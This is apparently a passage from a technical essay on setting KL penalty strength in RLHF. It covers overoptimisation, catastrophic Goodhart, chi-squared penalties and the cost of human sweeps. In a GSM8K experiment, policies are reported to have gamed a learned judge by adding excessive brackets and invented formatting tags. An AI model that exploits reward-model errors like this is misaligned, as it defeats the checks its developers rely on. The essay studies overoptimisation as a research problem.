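The shape of the curve might carry over even if the constants do not, since it fitted GPT-4's win rates reasonably well. A developer could then estimate the two constants from human ratings at two short distances and calculate the peak. However, the result is sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose that a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, which puts the true peak at 55 nats, and that people rate policies at 4 and 16 nats. If the measured gain at 16 nats is 5% too high, the calculated peak is at 100 nats. If it is 5% too low, the calculated peak is at 34 nats. When the gain is the log-odds of beating the reference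 policy, reducing the standard error to 5% of the gain takes more than 4,000 judgements at 16 nats alone.

If the formula were right, such errors would reduce the gain only slightly, because the curve is flat near its top. The developer would still get 94% of the best gain at 100 nats and 98% at 34 nats.

A wrong formula is much more dangerous. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a bad answer, suppose we know the exact gains at β = 2 and β = 1. Fitting the quadratic formula to these two points puts the peak at 2.6 nats. The actual peak is at 0.67 nats, and at 2.7 nats the policy is already much worse than the reference. Averaging over many prompts smooths out sudden drops like this one if they occur at different distances. It helps much less when the same kind of bad answer takes over on many prompts, as happened with the wrong-language translations.

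## Ways of setting the strength when quality can be measured

A developer who can measure quality doesn't need a fitted formula. They can tune the model at several penalty strengths, have people or a gold reward model judge the results, and keep the strength that works best.

One way to produce those settings is to train a separate policy for each penalty strength, β. Another is to train once with no penalty, save the model at intervals and keep the best saved version. Training once takes far less compute, but it gives an equally good model only if a penalty has the same effect as stopping training early.

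### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues tested this using PPO, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they varied β and plotted the gold score against the KL distance, every run followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the score at any given distance was no higher than without a penalty. They describe the effect as similar to early stopping.

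The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance. This is expected in theory, because the best policy for a given β has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL distance, and the penalty pushes training towards that policy. But the gold score at that distance was no higher, so the gap between the two scores widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO may be part of the reason. It limits each update, which also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, so even the runs without a KL penalty were partly restrained. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

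A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions with a variant of GRPO. They made only one update per batch of answers, so a PPO-style limit on updates had no effect. GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons for the reward models and later judged the tuned models' answers against the dataset's own. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

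| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

When each run was stopped at its best point, runs with a penalty had win rates 4 to 9 points higher than runs without one. The win rates would have been the same if both kinds of run had followed the same curve. Some of the difference may come from the search, since the researchers chose the best of several values of β but had only one setting without a penalty. A run without a penalty may also pass its peak so quickly that no version is saved there.

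Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss, where, as Tang and Munos showed, it does not act as the intended penalty. Ackermann and colleagues' results therefore show that some restraint beat early stopping alone, but not how well the standard penalised reward would have done.

The two findings are compatible if PPO's limit on updates already has much of the effect of a penalty. A developer using PPO can reasonably try early stopping first. If the algorithm has no such limit, a run without a penalty is a poor substitute for a sweep of β.

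### A grid, a KL target or a stopping point

The most direct method is a grid search, which trains one policy at each of several values of β. The values should be close together, because the KL distance can change steeply with β. For summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 in steps of 0.01. It makes sense to start with the strongest penalty, because overshooting the peak lowers quality more than stopping short of it by the same factor. A new reward model usually needs a new grid because its scores may have a different scale.

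A grid doesn't control the variation in KL distance between random seeds. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a target distance and letting the training code adjust β. At each step t, the code computes the relative error and updates β:

e_t = (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1·e_t).

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the policy is at 9 nats and β is 0.05. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.051. If the policy is at 5.4 nats instead, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1% to 0.0495. The adjustments continue until the distance matches the target.

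The limit stops a noisy measurement from changing β sharply, but it also slows the controller, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. That was acceptable in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, which ran for about 1,950 steps (two million training episodes in batches of 1,024). It could be too slow for a short run with a high learning rate.

With a controller, the developer chooses a target KL distance instead of a penalty coefficient. This target doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. However, the controller controls only the average distance across prompts, so the policy can still move very far on some of them. Finding the best target also requires the same human judgements as a grid search.

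Early stopping needs no controller. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so versions saved at equal intervals are evenly spaced in the square root of KL, the scale their formulas use.

Saving several versions of the policy during one run can take much less compute than training a separate policy for each value of β. For the largest policy in the Stiennon project, a single run with six saved versions would take about 320 GPU-days, while six runs with different values of β would take about 1,900. But a version saved partway through a run to a larger KL distance has had less training at its current distance than a policy held there by a penalty, and the AlpacaFarm results suggest that this can matter.

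### Moving the reference during training

Another procedure periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, so the penalty measures distance from a more recent model. If every round of training reaches its optimum, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The first round gives a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(r̂/β), and the second, which uses that policy as its reference, gives one proportional to π_ref·e^(2r̂/β). After i rounds, the policy is the same as a single run with a penalty of β/i would produce.

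Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice by tuning models to summarise Reddit posts. By default, they reset the reference every 200 steps. Their gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which they used to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

| Win rate on summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
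| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets gave much better results for three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The values of β were far higher with resets, at 0.2 to 0.4 for the smaller Pythia model. At a β of 0.3, the sixth round corresponds in theory to a single run at 0.05. The researchers had tried a range of values that included 0.05 with a fixed reference, but none matched the results with resets.

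The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by i in round i, which in theory gives the same optimum in every round as resetting the reference. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. They think a recent reference keeps the policy near a region it has already reached where the reward model is accurate, whereas a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model does not.

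During one run with resets, they measured the reward model's loss on pairs of the policy's answers, using the gold model's preferences as labels. After each reset, the proxy score jumped and then levelled off. The loss fell only after that, so a developer who ended each round when the proxy score stopped improving would miss much of the benefit. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but 400 steps per round took too much compute for regular use.

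Resets are equivalent to a weaker β if the KL term implements the exact penalised objective, which it probably did not in these experiments. Part of the advantage of resets could therefore come from the form of the penalty. Resets also did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three AlpacaFarm models, so the ranking changes with the task.

### Restraints that depend on where the policy goes

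KL distance does not distinguish between kinds of change to the policy. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can increase its KL distance through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, while a small but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly. A penalty that targeted only harmful changes could let the policy move further from its starting point safely.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, built such a restraint from the reward model's training data. They gave the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token of the answers in that data. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below 0.0001. When the policy writes an unsupported token, training assigns a value of −15 to the partial answer ending in that token, so the policy learns to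 avoid it. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value.

The rule does identify answers that the reward model scores unreliably. The researchers paired each answer that a policy wrote during training with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. Across three runs, the proxy and gold models gave the same answer the higher score in 72% to 76% of pairs when every token was supported, but in 58% to 62% when some were not. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew as training continued.

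Dai and colleagues compared their method with KL penalties of several strengths. With the KL penalties, the gold score rose consistently only near the starting policy, while with their method it kept rising at larger distances. This fits Gao and colleagues' findings. Changing the penalty strength β may only move the policy along one quality-distance curve, whereas restraining particular tokens can produce a different curve.

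The most realistic test of the new method used a reward model trained on existing preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge. The method beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158. PPO without a KL penalty won 50.8% and then 46.8%. The test did not include a run with only a KL penalty, the comparison a developer choosing β would most want.

The method also requires a threshold. Values from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked, but progress was slower at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. An error that is rare but not extremely rare can pass any of the working thresholds. The bad answer in the earlier three-answer example has a reference probability of 0.001, so the rule would not affect it if the comparison data contained it at that rate and each answer were a single token.

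Gradient regularisation, the method that did best on AlpacaFarm, needs no model of the training data. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploitable errors often appear as sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a small change to the answer changes the score a lot. They therefore penalise the squared length of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. The code estimates this penalty by computing the gradient, taking a tiny step along it, computing the gradient again and using the difference. In one of their mathematics experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

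This replaces one coefficient with another, since the strength of the gradient penalty needed tuning in the experiments with reward models, just as β did. The researchers also warn that the method could favour an error that covers a broad, flat region. Their supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

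### Many penalty strengths from one trained model

A developer can also approximate a sweep of β after training a single policy. The formula for the optimum contains the reward only through e^(r̂/β), and the ratio of the tuned policy to the reference policy reveals that factor up to a constant. Raising the ratio to a power w therefore gives the optimum for a penalty of β/w:

π_{β/w}(y) = π_ref(y) [π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^w / Z,

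where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A w of 0 gives back the reference policy, a w of 1 gives the tuned policy, and a w of 2 has the same effect as halving β.

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoid this by applying the formula one token at a time. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Their method runs both models and samples from

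logits = w·(tuned model's logits) + (1 − w)·(reference model's logits).

They tested it on Reddit summaries. They tuned a T5-Large model with a β of 0.1, then used six values of w to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained separate models at those penalties. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitations and the retrained models had similar win rates, even where w was above 1, and both produced better summaries with penalties weaker than the original β. In another case, the method correctly indicated that the penalty should be stronger.

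Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to narrow the range of β, then retraining at only the most promising values. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but gave worse results in their tests.

The token-by-token version is an approximation, and the three-answer example shows how it can mislead. Suppose each answer has two tokens, and the dull and bad answers share their first token. We train at a β of 1 and set w to 2 to imitate a β of 0.5. The exact policy for a β of 0.5 would give the bad answer 32% of the time, for a true quality of −0.37. The approximation gives it 12% of the time, for a true quality of 0.48, so halving β appears to improve on the 0.34 obtained at a β of 1. A developer who then retrained at 0.5 would get a policy worse than the reference.

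The error arises because the first token's logit reflects only how well the answers that begin with it do on average. At a weaker penalty, the rare answer with a very high score should count for more than that average suggests. The error reverses when we go from a weak penalty to a stronger one. If we train at a penalty of 0.5 and set w to a half, the bad answer appears 4.1% of the time instead of the correct 3.2%, so the stronger penalty looks somewhat worse than it is. Interpolating back from a weakly penalised model may therefore be safer than extrapolating from a strongly penalised one.

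Very large values of w can also garble the text for reasons unrelated to β. With a w of 10, a 7-billion-parameter chat model ran words together when asked about making a fake credit card. This could come from extrapolating so far, in which case a policy actually trained at a tenth of the original β might not do it. The formula also assumes that the trained policy is the optimum, π_β, so stopping training well short of the optimum adds further error.

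### Using the proxy score as a limit

A developer could instead limit the proxy score itself. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as constrained PPO, and Dai and colleagues adapted it as a baseline. Dai and colleagues first ran PPO without a KL penalty several times and plotted the gold score against the proxy score. From these plots they took the lowest proxy score at which further optimisation reduced the gold score. They then trained the policy in a new run to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

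The procedure requires measuring true quality throughout several runs, each long enough for quality to decline. With human judges, that is at least as expensive as a sweep of β. The threshold must also hold in a run with a different objective. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty changes the relationship between proxy and gold scores, so a threshold measured without a penalty may be wrong in a run that minimises KL.

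In Dai and colleagues' constrained runs, the proxy score stayed near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change and answer length varied unpredictably. Their version may have been weaker than the original, which combined several rule-based rewards instead of using one learned model. They also changed how the algorithm adjusts the constraint's weight, because the original adjustment was too slow for their short runs.

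### What a human sweep costs

Resets, gradient regularisation and realignment can all reduce the training needed or improve the result, but the developer still has to compare the candidates. Suppose that people prefer one policy to the reference policy 61% of the time and another 57% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed for each policy is

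n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [0.61·0.39 + 0.57·0.43] / (0.61 − 0.57)² ≈ 2,400.

Comparing six settings would take about 14,000 judgements, or about 470 hours at two minutes each. Six settings also give 15 pairs to compare, so some differences may look significant by chance. Dividing the significance level by 15 corrects for this, but raises the total to about 26,000 judgements.

A four-point difference in win rate is fairly coarse. If the peak is 61% and the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues holds for win rates, a policy at 57% is at either about four times the best KL distance or about a thirteenth of it. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 16 times as many judgements as detecting a four-point one, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

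The developer can reduce the number of judgements needed by first screening out failed policies, then having people compare the remaining ones directly with one another. Distinguishing a policy that beats the reference 61% of the time from one that is no better than the reference takes only about 320 judgements per policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a policy with a 61% win rate against the reference should beat one with a 57% win rate in about 54% of direct comparisons. Detecting that preference takes about 1,150 direct comparisons, whereas comparing each policy separately with the reference takes 4,700 judgements in total.

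The winning setting's measured quality will tend to be too high, because luck partly determines which setting wins. If six policies were equally good and each had 2,400 judgements, the best-looking one would appear about 1.3 points better than it was. Judging the winner again on new prompts would remove that bias.

### Coefficients in current recipes

Recent values of β vary with the task and the algorithm. For instruction following on AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.15 with a fixed reference, and 0.1 worked best for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they reset the reference, they tried 0.2 to 0.5. Their version of GRPO does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so these values are not on the same scale as the 0.01 that *Mending the Holes* used for translation. InstructGPT's best range was 0.01 to 0.02, using PPO and a different reward model.

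Some developers now use no penalty when a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025, dropped the penalty to let the model move further from its starting point. The Kimi K2 team kept it for stability.

Dropping the penalty makes sense if the reward stays accurate as the policy changes. A program that compares a final number with the correct one is just as accurate when the reasoning is unfamiliar, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point. A learned judge may become less accurate on unfamiliar reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their learned judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer.

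| Accuracy on GSM8K | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks answers, 0.5B policy | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program checks answers, 1.5B policy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model judges, 0.5B policy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judges, 1.5B policy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the smaller policy scored 8 points lower with the KL penalty than without it, while the larger policy scored about the same. When a language model judged the answers and there was no penalty, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before fine-tuning to 1.9%. Policies added excessive brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage, even though its strength, β = 0.05, had not been tuned for the task.

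An automatic check can still reward the wrong thing. The GSM8K reward included up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. Without regularisation, the smaller policy followed the format more closely than it did under gradient regularisation but answered fewer questions correctly. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the accuracy of a policy trained without regularisation on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000.

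## Reward errors that no penalty strength contains

With some kinds of reward error, a policy can get an enormous average score while staying very close to the reference policy. No value of β then rules out worthless policies, so a sweep of β cannot find a good setting. Whether this can happen depends on how often the reference policy's answers have very large errors.

### Light and heavy tails

A normal distribution has light tails. If a reward model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, an error above 5 points occurs about three times in ten million answers, and an error above 10 points occurs about once in 10²³ answers.

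Suppose instead that the error follows a power law, which has heavy tails, and exceeds t points with probability 1/t³ for any t of at least 1. Errors above 10 occur once in a thousand answers, and errors above 100 once in a million. The standard deviation is 0.87, so errors on most answers look no more erratic than under the normal distribution.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The best policy for a given β weights each answer by e^(r̂/β). If the proxy score r̂ is heavy-tailed, these weights have an infinite sum, so no β has a best policy for training to approach.

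### High scores at almost no KL distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. In its reassuring case, quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. True quality under the best policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The best policy weights each answer by e^(r̂/β), which splits into one factor for quality and another for error. If the error is independent of quality, its factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels. The policy's answers are then as good as they would be under a perfect reward model with the same β, and the errors only add KL distance.

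The other result does not require the errors to be independent of true quality. If true quality has light tails but the errors give the proxy score a heavy tail, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores at any KL distance above zero, while true quality stays at about the reference level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

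We can build such a policy by making answers above a high threshold slightly more common, without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The table uses the power-law error above, and the policy in each row raises the average score by 10 points.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it, before | Share after | Average error above it | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 6.7% | 150 | 0.68 |
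| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.67% | 1,500 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.067% | 15,000 | 0.013 |

Raising the share of extreme errors from q to p adds about p·log(p/q) nats of KL divergence. In each successive row, the extreme errors are ten times larger, so the policy has to produce them only a tenth as often. The logarithm grows only from 11 to 16 to 20, so the total divergence falls towards zero. With normally distributed errors of the same standard deviation, a 10-point rise would require at least 67 nats.

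Average true quality barely changes because true quality has light tails. If it is normally distributed, a KL distance of 0.013 nats can change its average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

A KL target, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used, does not solve the problem, because a fixed KL budget limits the possible gain in quality but not the possible gain from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues think quality would probably end up near the reference model's level.

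They also show that the problem isn't specific to KL by considering a policy that keeps only answers above a score threshold. If quality and error are independent standard normals, an answer that scores 10 has an average quality of 5. With the power-law error, an answer that scores 100 almost certainly has an error near 100, and its quality is no better than average. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect rewards under light-tailed noise but leaves heavy tails to future work.

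### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens represent a language model's answers poorly.

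Sampling reveals little about very rare texts, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by 0.026 points. With the same KL divergence, a policy could give only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's, which would raise the average far more.

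These results are consistent with light tails but don't establish them. A sample of 16,000 gives almost no information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The results also measure scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if heavy tails in quality cancelled them out. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. For one experiment, they made the scores heavy-tailed artificially.

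One objection to the heavy-tailed theorem is that real scores have a maximum, because a model with a finite context can write only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues accept this but reply that a score can follow a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide enough range to cause the same problem. In the power-law example, capping the error at 100 would still allow a 10-point rise at a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. A cap close to the range of ordinary scores would help much more, but it has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

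Training may also never find these policies. A run of two million samples, the length of Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, has about a 0.2% chance of drawing a one-in-a-billion answer from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that the proxy score and KL distance will more likely grow together, which could still let quality improve. The penalty doesn't rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but nobody has shown that it occurs in ordinary RLHF.

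### Why quality peaks even with light tails

If real reward models have light tails, the reassuring theorem seems to contradict the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because error and quality are not independent, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a flawed score's effect on the tuned policy depends on how the error varies with true quality. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a bad answer, no error exceeds 7 points, so the error distribution can't have heavy tails. Quality still peaks and then falls, because the worst answer has the 7-point error.

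The error does not even have to favour poor answers on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is a standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. Among answers that score above 1, average quality is 0.74. Among those above 3, it is only 0.34, because mediocre answers with lucky errors now greatly outnumber excellent ones. At very high thresholds the average climbs again but never exceeds 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since the better of the mediocre answers need slightly less luck.)

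Light tails therefore rule out arbitrarily high scores at tiny KL distances, but they don't rule out a peak.

### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

Some researchers replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. If tuning makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, that answer contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average.

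This closes the loophole in the power-law example. The three policies in the table have χ² divergences of about 4,500, 45,000 and 440,000, and the policies with smaller KL divergences have larger χ² divergences. If the reference answers' scores have a finite standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√χ², whatever the shape of the tail.

A χ² penalty also changes the form of the best policy. Suppose we subtract γ/2 times χ² from the average proxy score, where γ is the strength. The factor of one half makes the penalty nearly equal to a KL penalty for small changes. The best policy then multiplies each answer's reference probability by 1 + (r̂ − c)/γ, or by zero if that is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example, the difference is large:

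| Strength (β or γ) | Bad answer, KL | True quality, KL | Bad answer, χ² | True quality, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.34 | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 31.9% | −0.37 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | −2.98 | 2.0% | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 100% | −3.00 | 10.9% | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 100% | −3.00 | 40.6% | −0.62 |

With the χ² penalty, quality peaks at 0.92, compared with 0.35 for KL, and the strength can be off by a factor of ten without a severe loss of quality. But a weak enough penalty still ruins the policy.

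The improvement depends on the bad answer being rare. If the reference policy agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time, always agreeing only doubles the probability of those answers. The χ² divergence is then only 1, and neither penalty does much to discourage this agreement.

Zhang and colleagues study a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on any divergence of order above 1 also limits the average proxy score. In their experiments, proxy and gold scores agreed better under higher orders than under KL. The theorem rules out runaway proxy scores but does not show that true quality improves.

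### Guarantees and tests of the chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned the idea into a small change to DPO called χPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalising χ² and KL together. Leaving out constants, they show that the policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

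√C·ε + γC + ε²/γ.

Here ε is the typical error in the learned score differences on the reference policy's answers, and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's χ² divergence from the reference. The second term reflects the harm from too strong a penalty, and the third reflects the harm from too weak a one. They balance at γ = ε/√C. The bound depends only on the comparison policy's distance from the reference, not the tuned policy's, so the tuned policy should do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee, and Huang and colleagues construct a case where it does badly at every β.

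The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the method can represent their true reward. It therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not a shared bias among labellers. Its constants are also very large. One is e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards, which is about 3,000 when R is 4. A developer can still use the scaling. Because ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, four times as many comparisons would justify halving γ.

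Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Strength | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

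χPO also stayed much closer to the reference by KL than DPO did at the same strength, so comparing the methods at equal strength overstates χPO's advantage. Their best results differ by less than their standard errors. χPO clearly protects against a bad setting, since its worst result is 48.0%, compared with 0.5% for DPO.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between proxy score and true quality among the reference policy's answers. They prove that

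gain in quality / σ* ≥ (1/ρ) [ gain in score / σ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ],

where σ* is the standard deviation of true quality among those answers. The part of the score that quality doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − ρ² in standardised units, and χ² limits how far tuning can inflate its average. Maximising the right-hand side means subtracting √χ² from the score with a strength of σ√(1 − ρ²). Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the tuned policy must be better than the reference. It may still be past its peak, because Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if it falls below the reference.

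The experiments tested the χ² penalty in five settings. In the language-model setting, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. With each penalty at its best strength, the median score over five seeds was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the model before tuning and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL seeds (0.27), but χ² worked well over a wider range of strengths.

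Their other settings involve long sequences of actions, and there they penalise changes in the situations the policy reaches as well as in its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change to each choice but leads to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

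### Whether a strength still has to be chosen

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula comes closest to removing the need to choose a penalty strength, because ρ can be estimated before any tuning from human ratings of the reference policy's answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the same formula.

In the three-answer example, the true ρ is 0.87 and the formula gives a strength of 0.30. The resulting policy's true quality is 0.88, close to the best that χ² can achieve. But a few hundred rated reference answers would probably not include the bad one. Score and quality are perfectly correlated among the dull and good answers, so the estimate of ρ would be 1. The formula would then give a penalty strength of zero, and the tuned policy would give the bad answer every time.

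Huang and colleagues have a similar problem. Their best γ depends on the comparison policy's true reward and how far that policy is from the reference, and they say it is unclear how to choose γ from data. When nothing is known in advance, they suggest making γ proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This gives a weaker guarantee, and the constant of proportionality still has to be chosen.

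A developer who switches to χ² can therefore search a coarser grid of penalty strengths, and a poor choice will probably do less damage. Choosing the best strength still requires measuring the tuned policies' quality. These language-model tests used GPT-4o and a larger reward model to do so, and it remains untested whether human judges would find the same wide range of safe settings.

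## What the training run alone can reveal about the peak

A developer can locate the peak using human judgements of the tuned policy, but may need thousands of them. Every training run also produces data that requires no human judgement, including the proxy score, the KL distance, the loss, the sampled answers and the models' internal activations. The developer cannot locate the peak from this data without an assumption about the reward model's errors.

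### Two cases with identical records

In the earlier three-answer example, the third answer is rare and has a proxy score of 4, but its true value is −3. Suppose its true value is +3 instead, and nothing else changes.

| β | KL distance | Proxy score | True quality if the third answer is worth −3 | True quality if it is worth +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
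| 2 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 2.45 | −0.37 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 6.86 | 3.99 | −2.98 | 2.99 |

Quality peaks at a β of 0.88 in the first case but never peaks in the second, where the best policy always gives the third answer. Training never uses the true values, so the samples, losses, gradients and activations are also the same in both cases. Any rule that chooses β from these records must choose the same β in both. Choosing 0.88 loses about 2.4 points in the second case, and choosing 0.2 produces almost the worst possible policy in the first.

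A developer could probably tell which case applied by reading a few dozen samples at a β of 0.5. But that requires a human to judge the tuned policy's output, which the developer hoped to avoid.

A limit on the reward model's errors would separate the two cases. If no score is wrong by more than ε points, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most ε times the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. When β falls from 1 to 0.5, those changes add up to 0.87 and the proxy score rises by 1.44. If ε is 1, true quality must therefore rise by at least 1.44 − 0.87 = 0.57. This limit also rules out the first case, where the third answer's score is 7 points too high.

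Knowing how the errors are distributed would also help. If they are normal and independent of true quality, for example, quality never peaks and the developer can keep weakening the penalty.

The most practical assumption is that the new run will follow the same quality-distance curve as an earlier run whose quality people measured. This is reasonable if only the random seed has changed, but much less safe with a new reward model, which may have different errors.

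### Plateaus in the proxy score and the loss

Developers often stop training when the proxy score levels off. In theory, the proxy score rises with 1/β at a rate equal to its variance among the policy's answers, so a plateau means that those answers now have similar proxy scores, whether or not they are good.

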